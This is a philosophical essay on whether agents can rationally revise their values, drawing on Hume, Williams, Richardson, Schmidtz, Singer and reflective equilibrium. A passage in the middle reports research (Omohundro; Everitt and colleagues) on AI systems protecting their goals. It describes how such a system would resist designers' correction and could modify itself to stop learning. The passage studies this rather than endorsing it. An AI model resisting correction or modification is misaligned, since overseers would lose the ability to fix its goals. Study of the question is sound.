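# Can an agent rationally revise its own values through introspection and self-modelling?

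## What it is to revise a value, and why the question is hard

Whether an agent can rationally revise its values is a question in the theory of practical reason, the part of philosophy that studies how reflection can settle what to do. The question arises for any agent that can ask whether it is right to care about the things it cares about. People ask this when they wonder whether they have given too much of their lives to ambition, or whether they owe strangers more than they give. An agent has to answer with the mind and values it already has, even though those are what it is questioning. Philosophers disagree about whether such an answer can be rational, and those who think it can disagree about how.

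Here, a *value* is something an agent cares about or judges worth pursuing, and is disposed to act on. Someone who thinks chess is worthwhile but has never wanted to play it does not value chess in this sense. Some values are means to other values. A person may want money only because it buys security, but want security for its own sake, which makes security a *final end* for that person.

The remaining terms concern how agents find out about their own judgements and values. An *intuition* is a judgement that seems true without the agent being aware of the reasoning behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intuition* includes among its examples the judgement that torturing a cat for fun is wrong. A claim can keep seeming true after a person stops believing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than the other after the viewer has measured both and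 knows they are equal. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested that some moral intuitions may behave the same way. If so, a moral claim can still seem true to someone who has rejected it for good reasons.

*Introspection* is finding out about one's own mental states by attending to them rather than by observing one's behaviour. According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people have no direct introspective access to the non-conscious causes of their beliefs. An agent that wants to know about those causes needs a *self-model*, a representation of how its own mind works, including what causes its judgements and choices. For example, a man who knows that he judges his colleagues harshly when he has not eaten has a small part of such a model, and he may have learned this more from his wife's remarks than from introspection.

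### Five kinds of change

A woman sends money each month to a charity that drills wells, and one day she stops. At least five things could have happened, and only some of them involve a change in her final ends.

She may have learned that the wells run dry within a year. In that case she has corrected a false belief and no longer wants to support this charity, but she still cares as much about people without water. Or the wells may work, but she has found another charity that supplies twice as many people for the same money, so she has chosen a better means to the same end.

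Another possibility is that she began with only a vague wish to help, and has come to think that helping people means enabling them to run their own affairs, which drilling wells for them does not do. In that case, she has made her end more specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Practical Reason* gives success in a career and loyalty to friends as examples of ends that people have without being clear what they require. Until they are clearer about this, they have no definite end to find the means to. Philosophers including Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson have treated this clarification as a task for reason.

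She may instead care about the villagers as much as ever but now care more about her children's schooling, so the relative weight of her ends has changed. Finally, she may have stopped caring about strangers altogether, and so dropped an end. She would have adopted an end if she had begun to care about the suffering of fish for its own sake.

The cancelled payment looks the same to an onlooker in each case, and the woman herself may not be sure which change she has undergone. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) distinguish preferences that shift because someone has learned something about the world from preferences that shift fundamentally. Their opening example is a child who wanted to be a firefighter and now prefers to work as a tax accountant. The person may have learned something about fire stations, or may now want something different from life. Strohmaier and Messerli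 also consider, and argue against, the possibility that only information ever changes. A rough test is to imagine telling the earlier self the new facts. If the donor would have cancelled the payment on hearing them, her final ends have not changed.

Sorting the cases matters because philosophers disagree about some more than others. Almost everyone accepts that correcting beliefs and choosing better means can be rational, including those who think final ends can't be rationally criticised. Changes of weight are less settled, though even a sceptic about ends can allow that a person should put professional success ahead of leisure if success matters more to that person. Specification raises more serious difficulties, because there are no clear criteria for doing it well. Adopting or dropping a final end is the hardest case, and most of the arguments are about it.

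Reaching a verdict about a value is also different from changing it. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, imagines someone who realises that the value she places on her appearance gets in the way of a deeper commitment to equality. She concludes that she ought not to value her appearance so much, yet she still does. Her opinion about what she should value has changed, but a full revision would require her to care less about her appearance too.

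### Reasons and blows to the head

A concussion, a sedative or a month of bad sleep can leave a person indifferent to strangers. Each changes what the person cares about without giving them a reason to change it, so the result is not a rational revision, even if it happens to be an improvement. In a rational change, the agent takes some consideration to count in favour of the new attitude, changes because of it, and would be open to changing back if the consideration turned out to be false. Callard contrasts people who work to acquire new values with someone who ends up with an ulcer or an inheritance without having done anything to bring it about.

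None of this requires an explicit argument or a moment of decision. Fear is fitting when the danger is real and unfitting when the person knows the thing is harmless, yet hardly anyone becomes afraid by deliberating. Values may also respond to reasons without deliberation.

Fatigue is the hard case because it produces thoughts that look like reasons. A woman who lies awake at three in the morning, convinced that her work is worthless, can usually say why. Whether she has revised her values or is showing a symptom of fatigue depends on whether the same considerations still move her after she has slept. Likewise, some of what a person notices under the influence of a drug may hold up the next day. A change that passes this test may still be a bad one, because people change their values for poor reasons as well as good ones, and the agent needs a standard to tell the two kinds of reason apart.

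### The dilemma about standards

To revise a value rationally, an agent must judge it by some standard. If that standard is another of the agent's values, the judgment looks circular, because the agent is using part of its outlook to justify the rest. If the standard lies outside all of the agent's values, it is unclear why the agent should care about it.

Callard illustrates the circularity with an agent who has exactly three values, V1, V2 and V3. The agent cannot simply ask whether V1 is valuable, because it already values V1 and will take its worth for granted when answering. It can set V1 aside by asking whether someone who values only V2 and V3 should also value V1. But if the answer is no, the agent learns nothing about what to do, because it is not someone who values only V2 and V3.

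The agent might do better to check whether all three values fit together. This can reveal real conflicts, which may be more common than the charge of circularity suggests. In *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, Millgram reports that well-worked-out and coherent ethical positions are rare, and that most positions, including his own, prove incoherent when he examines them from the inside. This is one philosopher's experience, not a survey, but readers will probably recognize it. An agent whose values contradict each other has plenty to revise without outside help. However, the contradictions don't determine which of the conflicting values should give way, and the check would not catch someone whose values were consistent but vile.

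Callard draws a related paradox from the philosopher Galen Strawson about whether the agent itself brings about the change. If a new value follows rationally from the old ones, the agent has only worked out what it was already committed to. But if the new value has no rational connection to the old ones, acquiring it does not seem to be the agent's own doing.

Perhaps, then, the standard should lie outside the agent. According to realism about value, some truths about value hold independently of everyone's evaluative attitudes (states that favour or disfavour something, such as desires or approvals). An agent could then be wrong about what matters in the way it can be wrong about the boiling point of water. But it is hard to explain why such truths should matter to an agent who is unmoved by them. In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo discusses Peter Railton's much-quoted 1986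 remark that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that what is good for a person might fail to engage them in any way. Fanciullo's example is Ann, whose job is tedious, whose family is manipulative and whose religion only shames her. It seems absurd to insist that all three are good for her anyway.

Railton's remark concerns only what is good *for* someone, so a moral duty might still bind a person who is entirely unmoved by it. Fanciullo also thinks the constraint is weaker than many have supposed. Someone who spends a lifetime enjoying food, books and dancing seems better off for that enjoyment even if they never value it. On that reading, an outside standard need not match anything the agent already values, as long as something in the agent responds to it.

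Philosophers disagree in a similar way about reasons for action. Bernard Williams held that an agent has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some motivation the agent already has. His opponents reply that thinking about a reason can create a new motivation. If they are right, the agent need not care about the standard in advance. But it still has to recognise the standard as a good one using only its present judgement, which brings back the worry about circularity.

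One compromise is idealisation, which defines what is valuable for an agent as what an improved version of that agent would value. The improved version is similar enough to the agent for its values to be of some interest, but different enough to find fault with the agent's current ones. Someone must still say which changes count as improvements. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith lists circularity first among his worries about the view, which he had been inclined to accept.

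### Neurath's ship

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath described this predicament for knowledge in general when, in 1921, he compared people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. They have no dry land to start from, so whenever they remove a beam they must replace it at once, while the rest of the ship holds them up. In time they may replace every timber, but never all at once. Neurath meant this as a contrast with Descartes, who had compared reforming his beliefs to pulling down a house and rebuilding it from the ground.

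Applied to values, the image makes the circularity somewhat less worrying. An agent can test one value by relying on others, as a sailor stands on one plank to mend the next, and can test those others later. Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that shipbuilders can replace a hull plank by plank only in dock, never at sea. They may be right about ships, and the objection also matters for values, because a dock corresponds to a standpoint outside one's values, and the dilemma is about whether anyone has such a standpoint.

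The comparison is also weaker because a rotten plank lets in water whatever anyone thinks of it, while it is much harder to say what would show that a value is faulty. The sign might be a clash with something else the agent cares about, the discovery that a conviction has a disreputable cause, or disappointment after years of living by it. The main views about value revision differ largely over which of these signs an agent should heed.

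### The drowning child and the suit

A single example will serve to compare them. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote while war, a cyclone and long-standing poverty were making refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. He imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, and the mud on his clothes is of no importance beside the child's life. Raise the cost from muddy clothes to a ruined suit, and set the case beside an ordinary purchase, and three claims emerge that many people would accept one at a time:

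1. One must save a nearby drowning child, even at the cost of a suit.
2. One may buy the suit instead of using the money to save a distant child.
3. Nothing morally relevant separates the two cases.

The three claims cannot all be true. If we have a duty to save the child in the pond, and nothing relevant separates the two cases, then we have the same duty to the distant child, and buying the suit is wrong.

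Singer gives up the view that buying the suit is permissible. He observes that people feel no shame about spending money on new clothes instead of famine relief, and says this attitude cannot be justified. His main premise is the general principle that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He uses the pond case to illustrate this principle, and denies that how people actually judge affects whether his conclusion follows.

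Someone who wants to keep the permission can look for a difference between the cases, and the obvious one is distance. Singer replies that being close to a person may make us more likely to help them, but does not show that we ought to help them first. He allows that we might judge a neighbour's needs better than a stranger's, but thinks relief workers on the spot have removed most of that advantage. Another possible difference is that millions of others could save the distant child. Singer asks whether the duty at the pond would shrink if other people stood around it doing nothing, and finds the idea absurd.

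Hardly anyone rejects the duty to save the child drowning in the pond. When Singer asks his students whether it matters that they would ruin their shoes or be late for work, they brush the question aside. Still, logic alone does not rule out rejecting that duty to avoid the conclusion of Singer's argument.

Suppose that a man who has accepted all three claims puts the suit back on the rack and sends the money abroad. He may have learned that aid does arrive, after believing that it never did. Or he may have wanted all along to help, and found out that his money would do more good abroad than in the cause he used to support. In both cases he has revised no final end. But perhaps he had always wanted to be a decent person, and has now specified that end by deciding that decency extends to people he will never meet. Perhaps he has reweighted his ends, so that looking well dressed counts for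 less than it did, or adopted a new one by beginning to care about distant strangers for their own sake. In these last three cases, we can ask what could have made the change rational.

On the view that philosophers usually trace to David Hume, he can learn by reasoning that his claims conflict and what he would give up with each choice, but not what to care about in the end. Others hold that he can test each claim only against the rest of what he accepts, adjusting his principles and his judgments about cases until they fit together, a state John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Those who regard intuitions as outputs of mental processes would have him ask what makes distance seem to matter, and trust the feeling only as far as its source is reliable. Still others think he settles what he values by making up his mind, so he can't answer the question by observing what he feels. And if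 people learn new values by living with them, he may have to start giving with only a vague sense of why it matters, and come to see the point later.

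## The view that reason cannot choose final ends

### Hume on reason and passion

The classic argument that reason cannot choose final ends comes from Hume's eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act and that it can never oppose a passion, by which he means roughly any desire, aversion or emotion.

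Hume begins by distinguishing reasoning that relates ideas to one another, as in mathematics, from reasoning that discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debt, so the arithmetic matters to him only because he wants to pay it. Likewise, someone indifferent to both a cause and its effect would not care that one leads to the other. The impulse to act therefore comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it. Hume infers that reason cannot hold a passion back either, since only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason cannot produce one. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

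A second argument is that passions cannot be true or false. A belief represents the world and can be false. Hume says a passion represents nothing, and that a man's anger no more refers to something else than his thirst or his height does. Because a passion represents nothing, it cannot be false, and so it cannot conflict with reason. We may call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads us to choose means that will not work, and even then the error is in the judgement. Apart from these cases, Hume thinks it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

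This still leaves room for people to change. Someone who longs for a fruit stops longing for it once convinced that it tastes bad. Hume can also explain why people often believe that reason has overruled their desires. Some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are calm, and we mistake them for reason because they cause little disturbance. On Hume's account, the man in the shop puts the suit back on the rack because his benevolence is stronger than his wish to look well dressed. He may credit an argument, but it only showed him where the money could go.

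The second argument is weaker than the first. Someone can fear a spider while knowing it is harmless. This fear involves no false belief, so Hume has to say that nothing is wrong with it, but most people, including the person who has it, would call it irrational.

Those who take from Hume the doctrine that reason governs means but not ends also face a difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the requirement to take the necessary means to one's ends is itself a norm, and it binds people whether or not they want to comply with it. Anyone who accepts that norm has to explain why no others can bind people in the same way. A more consistent sceptic would reject it too, which may have been Hume's own position.

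### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams gave the view its most influential modern form in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), which starts from an agent's "subjective motivational set", or S. An agent has an *internal* reason to act only if sound deliberation could lead from something in S to the action. An *external* reason would hold whatever S contained. Williams suspects that there are no external reasons.

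His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family would still say he has a reason to enlist even if they knew that nothing in his S could lead him to do so.

Williams objects that a reason must be something a person could act on, so it must be able to explain an action. The bare truth of the family's claim could not explain Owen's enlisting, because the claim is supposed to be true even while he has no wish to enlist. He would have to come to believe it, and gain a new motive in doing so. Defenders of external reasons want him to reach that belief by deliberating correctly, not by being swept away by his family's rhetoric. But he would have to deliberate from his existing motives. If they could not lead him to the belief, he could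 not reach it by deliberating, and if they could, he had an internal reason all along.

Much depends on whether deliberation must always start from a motive. Opponents point out that people change their beliefs in response to evidence without first wanting to believe anything, and ask why they could not respond to reasons for action in the same way. Williams considers a version of this reply, in which a rational agent has a general disposition to do whatever there is reason to do. He answers that this only postpones the problem, because we still need to know what such an agent believes when he believes that he has a reason. A realist can say that he believes a certain consideration counts in favour of acting, and that this needs no further analysis. Williams would find that obscure, and neither side has much left to say that could persuade the other. The structure of Williams's argument is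 also disputed. Finlay, in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, suggests that philosophers have widely misunderstood it, and finds weaknesses in four versions of the standard reading.

Williams gives deliberation a far larger role than Hume's description of reason as the slave of the passions suggests. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol. People can be wrong about their reasons in this way, and they can also be unaware of something in their own S (their subjective motivational set). By deliberating, an agent can combine several aims, for instance by scheduling them one after another, or settle which of two conflicting aims matters more to them. They can also work out what an aim amounts to, as when someone who wants an entertaining evening decides what would make it entertaining.

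Imagination can change S itself. Someone who pictures a thing in detail may stop wanting it, or may start to want it for the first time. Besides desires, S includes loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to judge things good or bad, and many of these are unselfish. Williams sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and thinks a theory of practical reasoning ought to preserve that vagueness.

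So the man with the suit may well have a reason to help distant children even if he feels nothing for them now, provided thinking vividly about their lives would engage something he already cares about. If it would not, Williams would let us call the man selfish or cruel and say that things would be better if he were different. But Williams would not let us call him irrational, a charge he describes as bluff.

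### Deliberating about ends

If S can change this much during deliberation, people do seem to reason about their ends. Aurel Kolnai argued as much in *Deliberation is of Ends*, and Williams credits him with the observation that discovering that one thing causes another is not yet practical reasoning. A chemist, for example, can find out what dissolves rust without deciding anything. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* lists Williams beside Kolnai as holding that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. David Wiggins reached a similar view through Aristotle, who seems to say that we deliberate only about means. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle's "means" include the constituents of an end, the things that would count in themselves as achieving it. Someone who wants to be a good father has to work out what being one consists in, and he cannot learn this by studying causes.

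Henry Richardson turned this idea into a theory. *Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994) treats specification as an alternative to both applying a rule and finding means. He argues that the ends we start with are not strict universal rules that cover every possible act, so we can make them more definite without contradicting them. In his earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), he responds to the worry that any specification will be arbitrary by arguing that one should choose the specification that gives the best fit among all one's ends. He applies this even to ends valued solely for their own sake. He also holds that any commitment can be revised, though not all of them at once.

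Garver, in *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book of that name, illustrates the idea with someone who sets out to become a doctor. The more she sees of medical training and practice, the better law school looks, until she drops her original end for one she now thinks better. Garver takes this as a case of revising an end by deciding what to do. But a follower of Hume can say that she learned some facts about medicine and that her deeper ends, perhaps interesting work and free weekends, never changed. Richardson would have to reply that those deeper ends were vague as well, and that in choosing law she also settled what she wanted from a working life. That seems true of many real careers, but it is hard to show in any one of them that no deeper end stayed fixed.

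Richardson accepts Williams's starting point, internalism, in a generalised form, so his deliberator still works from what she already cares about. He disagrees with the sceptic about where deliberation must stop. The sceptic expects it to stop at an ultimate end that is not open to reasoning, whereas Richardson thinks it does not have to stop at any particular point, and the person deliberating decides when to end it.

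In *Choosing Ends*, David Schmidtz (2008) tries to answer the sceptic on the sceptic's own terms, using only means and ends. He describes Kate, a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do with her life but badly wants to settle on something. She decides to become a surgeon, and in time pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier aim of settling on a career a *maieutic* end (from the Greek for midwifery), which is an end that one achieves by coming to have other ends.

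Schmidtz argues that surgery need not be a mere means to having a career, because the reasons for *choosing* an end can differ from the reasons for *pursuing* it. If Kate had wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to pursue surgery once she stopped caring about prestige. But her wish to settle on a career is satisfied once she settles on surgery, and surgery does not become pointless as a result. Similarly, Schmidtz says he may have cultivated his love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but he could still want to write after he retires.

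Schmidtz then asks whether the chain of justification must end in something unjustified, and suggests that it can form a circle instead. We start with an instinct to survive, and since people with something to live for are more likely to survive, we have a reason to acquire final ends. Once we have them, we need to survive to pursue them, so the goal of survival is no longer unjustified. He compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind. He concedes that the argument fails for someone who has no desire to live, unless another desire, such as a wish to be happy or to avoid boredom, can take its place.

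That concession means that Kate's choice is rational relative to something she already wanted, as Hume and Williams would expect. Many careers would also satisfy her wish for one, so to choose among them she has to rely on other ends, including ones she never chose, such as the wish to be good at what she does. Schmidtz has shown that a person can acquire a final end for good reasons without a standard from outside her values. But his example concerns someone who doesn't yet have a career, and it's harder to see how the same reasoning would lead a contented surgeon to conclude that surgery was never worth her devotion.

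Adrian Piper argues in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that if rationality consists in maximising the satisfaction of desires, as Humeans hold, then no one can rationally criticise, justify or revise the ends they happen to have. Some Humeans respond by appealing to desires about desires, such as a smoker's desire not to want cigarettes. Piper asks what gives the second desire authority over the first. If a third desire does, the question arises again, and without a stopping point that doesn't depend on desire, the agent could never decide anything with conviction. She argues elsewhere in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* that efficiency cannot provide this stopping point, because an action takes its value from its end. Someone who collects political favours to ruin their enemies acts vengefully, however efficiently they do it.

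The charge that Humeans cannot rationally criticise ends is too strong. They can criticise one end by appeal to a person's other ends, and Williams shows how much criticism this allows. The charge does hold in the case of someone whose ends are all vile and fit together well. Humeans mostly accept this, and say that such a person's fault is not irrationality. That admission is damaging only if one thinks that a rational person could not have such ends.

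### A pill that changes what an agent values

Piper's target, the agent that maximises the satisfaction of its desires, also appears in decision theory, where the argument against changing ends is more precise. A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents an agent's preferences. An agent that is offered a new utility function can evaluate the offer only with its present one.

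Suppose an agent values only A and is offered a pill that would make it value only B. Without the pill, it will keep producing A and end up with 10 units of A and none of B. With the pill, it will switch to producing B and end up with 2 units of A and 12 of B. Judged by its present values, taking the pill means 8 fewer units of A and no gain, so it refuses. It may know that it would be glad of the pill afterwards, but that gladness doesn't affect its choice unless it would lead to more A.

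In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) makes this argument about artificial agents and concludes that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He also discusses exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions.

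The argument still allows an agent to change its ends when the change serves the ends it has now. Suppose that the pill also brings 9 more units of A. The agent would then end up with 11 units of A instead of 10, so it takes the pill, even though it will then stop caring about A. An agent that others can blackmail might likewise gain, by its present standards, from becoming one that cannot bear to give in.

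The bribed agent also casts some doubt on Schmidtz's solution. Like Kate, it acquires an end for one reason and then pursues it for its own sake. But the 9 units of A are no evidence that B is worth pursuing. It can be rational to change one's values without having any reason to think the new ones are better, and someone who asks whether their values are the right ones usually wants to know whether there is such a reason.

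The refusal also depends on which desires count. On one version of the maximising view, a rational agent promotes its present aims. On another, described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it promotes all the aims it will have over its life. If the agent's later love of B counts as much as its present love of A, the pill looks attractive. This second version seems sensible for a young man saving for his old age, but in the case of pills it would recommend acquiring whatever desires are easiest to satisfy.

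### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when the argument for goal preservation holds. In one of their models, the agent acts on the world at each step and can pick any utility function to use at the next step. They compare three agents, which differ in the utility function they use to score the future and in the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that they expect to follow.

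| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects to act on | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or its future policy | Seeks it | Comes to care only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

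The hedonistic agent wants to be satisfied later, by whatever standard it has then. It does best by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the top score of 1. If it discounts each later step by a factor γ, its total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. With γ at 0.9, that is 10. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 permanently. From then on it has no reason to play well. The hedonistic agent would take the pill, since 12 units of B by its later standard beat 10 units of A, and it would prefer a pill that made it fully satisfied with every outcome.

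The ignorant agent scores the future by its present values but does not foresee that changing itself will change what it does. It expects to keep producing A after taking the pill, so it predicts 10 units either way. It therefore has no reason to refuse the pill, and may take it and end up with 2 units.

Only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goals. It foresees that the pill would turn it into a producer of B, scores that future by A, and refuses. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally well by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. They admit it is nearly true by definition that the agent performs well by that standard. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, whereas Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified.

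The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to value revision in general. It assumes that the world does not respond to the agent's changes to itself, which excludes the bribe of 9 extra units. It also assumes that the agent's utility function ignores those changes, so the agent has no preferences about what sort of agent to be. People do have such preferences. Callard's woman who wishes she cared less about her appearance would, by her present values, welcome a pill that made her less vain. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, but a bounded agent (one with limited time, memory and computing power) often cannot know this.

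Keeping one's goals is good only if the goals are good. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct it. A realistic agent that learns its values by replacing its utility function as evidence comes in will see future learning as a threat to its present function, and will want to modify itself so that it stops learning.

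### Being unsure what one values

That last problem suggests a reply to the whole argument. So far the agent has been certain that A is all that matters, but few people are so certain about anything they care about. Suppose instead that the agent wants to promote whatever is really valuable, and has a *credence*, or degree of belief, of 0.7 that this is A and 0.3 that it is B. It can then change what it pursues by changing its beliefs, without changing its final end.

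Suppose the agent finds evidence that is three times as likely if B is right as if A is. By Bayes' rule, its credence in B rises from 0.3 to (0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1), or about 0.56. Before the evidence, refusing the pill had an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and accepting it had one of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5. Afterwards, refusing is worth about 4.4 and accepting about 7.6, so the agent now accepts the pill. It would do so at any credence in B above 0.4.

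An agent like this also has a reason to keep learning. Suppose the evidence would turn up with probability 0.6 if B is right and 0.2 if A is. If the agent has to decide at once, its best choice is to refuse the pill, which has an expected value of 7. If it can look for the evidence first and take the pill only if the evidence turns up, the expected value rises to about 8.

The calculations assume that a unit of B, if B is what matters, is worth as much as a unit of A, if A is what matters. If a unit of B were worth half as much, accepting would come to 4.25 after the evidence, slightly less than refusing. The example does not specify the right exchange rate. The agent must also start with some credence in B. If that credence were zero, no evidence would raise it, so this kind of uncertainty cannot help with values that the agent has never thought of.

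It is harder to explain how any observation could be three times likelier if B is right. If "right" means "what I already care about most deeply", the explanation is fairly clear. Williams allows that people can be ignorant of what is in their own S, and they may learn something about it from boredom, envy or unexpected delight. But a woman who learns in this way that she never cared much about money has corrected a belief about herself, and her final ends may not have changed.

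If "right" means something more than this, the evidence has to bear on what is worth caring about. Elijah Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, proposes that attending to pleasure can show which things are desirable in themselves, and that learning what the things one desires are really like can show that they are incompatible. He also gives love and friendship a part in rationally adjusting ends. These are familiar ways of changing one's mind. A man who takes up the cello to impress someone and becomes absorbed in it does seem to have learned that playing is worth something apart from the impression it makes.

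Hume would say that the man has learned only that he enjoys the activity. To treat the pleasure as evidence of worth, the man must also assume that things which absorb him in this way tend to be worth doing. People also enjoy gossip and revenge, so he can't apply that assumption to every pleasure. To decide which pleasures to trust, he has to rely on other judgements about what is worthwhile, which he reached with the same mind and values.

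## The view that values can be tested only against one another

The cellist has to use some of his judgements to check others. Nelson Goodman thought that logicians are in the same position, as he argued in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast*, from the 1950s. Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, quotes the central passage, in which Goodman says that we justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and a rule by showing that it fits the inferences we accept in practice. When the two conflict, we change whichever we are less willing to keep. Goodman admitted that this "looks flagrantly circular", but called the circle virtuous. He held that agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification that either can have.

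We sometimes change a rule because we reject an inference it allows, and sometimes drop an inference because it conflicts with a rule we want to keep. The rule that whatever has happened every day so far will happen tomorrow fits most of what we expect, but it would also let a man who has woken up on 20,000 mornings infer that he will never die. We reject that inference, so we have to narrow the rule. A gambler who feels that red is due after five blacks may instead drop the inference, because he is unwilling to give up the rule that each spin is independent of earlier ones.

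### From rules of inference to moral principles

John Rawls brought this procedure into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium. It starts from what he called considered judgements. As Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium*, people make these when they are able to judge well, are in a fit state to do so and want to get the answer right. Judgements made in fear or anger do not count, nor do judgements the person stands to gain from. A man who wants a suit is therefore badly placed to judge whether it is permissible for him to buy it, though he can ask whether it is permissible for somebody else.

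Rawls also set aside judgements that people hold with little confidence. Knight argues in an earlier paper, *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, that this is a mistake. Suppose that principle P fits a person's tentative judgements about ten cases, while principle Q fits only one judgement, which the person holds with complete confidence. If only confident judgements count, the person has to favour Q without weighing the ten tentative judgements against the confident one. The ten might outweigh the one, and Knight thinks reflection should settle whether they do.

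The person then looks for principles that would explain the judgements. Usually none fits perfectly, so the person amends principles and judgements until they no longer conflict. In a *narrow* equilibrium, the principles match the initial judgements after minor adjustments. To reach a *wide* equilibrium, the person must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and other theories, such as those about what a person is or what morality is for. Any of the initial judgements may have to be abandoned.

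Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the wide version, required background theories to rest, at least in part, on judgements other than the ones they support. Knight illustrates the danger Daniels wanted to avoid with someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and who supports this with two theories: that people should not be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. If this person believes the second theory only because of the original conviction, the theories add no support to it.

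### Which of the three claims should go?

The man in the shop could reach an equilibrium by giving up any one of his three claims: that he has a duty at the pond, that he may buy the suit, and that the two cases do not differ in any relevant way.

He might give up his judgement that he may buy the suit. He looks for a principle that explains why he must wade into the pond, and finds Singer's. He sees that it also covers the distant child, and he finds nothing else in his outlook that supports an exception. His judgement about the suit was already suspect because he stood to gain from it.

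He might instead decide that the cases do differ. If the duty to rescue held at any distance, it would apply to his next purchase and the one after that, until he had little left. He may believe, as part of a broader theory of what morality is for, that it has to leave people room to lead their own lives. He would then look for a principle that distinguishes an emergency in front of him from a need that never ends. But if he believes the broader theory only because it lets him keep the suit, then by Daniels's condition it gives him no reason to do so.

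Finally, he might give up the duty to save the child at the pond. Suppose he has long believed that our only duty to strangers is not to harm them, and much of what he thinks about law and property depends on this. He could conclude that saving the child would be admirable but not required. Most people would think that conclusion refutes his theory. But in a wide equilibrium any judgement can be revised, so if his outlook is coherent after full reflection, the method gives no reason to reject it.

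Which claim an agent drops depends partly on how much it should care about keeping its original judgements compared with finding a simple theory. Descriptions of the method rarely address this trade-off.

### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model in which the trade-off is explicit. The agent has a set of *commitments*, the sentences it accepts on some topic, and a *theory*, a consistent set of principles. It first picks the theory that scores best with its initial commitments. Then it holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that score best with it. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything.

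The score is a weighted sum of three quantities, each with a maximum of 1:

- *Account* is 1 − (D/N)², where N is the number of sentences on the topic, counting a sentence and its negation as one. D rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the agent has not accepted.
- *Systematicity* is 1 − ((P − 1)/M)², where P is the number of principles and M is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
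- *Faithfulness* is 1 − (K/N)², where K is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

To apply this to the man in the shop, suppose that he starts with five judgements:

- **Pond:** one must save a nearby drowning child, even at the cost of a suit.
- **Road:** one must drive a bleeding stranger to hospital, even if it ruins the car seats.
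- **Suit:** one may buy a suit instead of saving a distant child.
- **Concert:** one may buy a concert ticket instead of saving a distant child.
- **Parity:** nothing morally relevant separates nearby rescues from distant ones.

Parity, together with Pond or Road, rules out both purchases. The man considers three principles. *Aid* is Singer's principle, taken here to imply Pond, Road and Parity and to rule out Suit and Concert. *Rescue*, which follows from Aid, requires him to save people in danger close at hand when he would lose only property, so it implies Pond and Road. *Liberty* lets him spend his money as he likes when nobody close at hand is in danger, so it implies Suit and Concert. The three principles and the five judgements make eight sentences.

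Beisbart and colleagues gave account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10 in their main examples. If the man adopts Aid and everything that follows from it, account and systematicity are both 1. He has dropped Suit and Concert, so faithfulness is 1 − (2/8)², or about 0.94, and his total is 0.994. If he adopts Rescue and Liberty instead, he drops only Parity but needs two principles, so faithfulness and systematicity are both 1 − (1/8)², or about 0.98, and his total is 0.990. He could also adopt Rescue and Liberty and keep Parity, but his commitments would then contradict one another.

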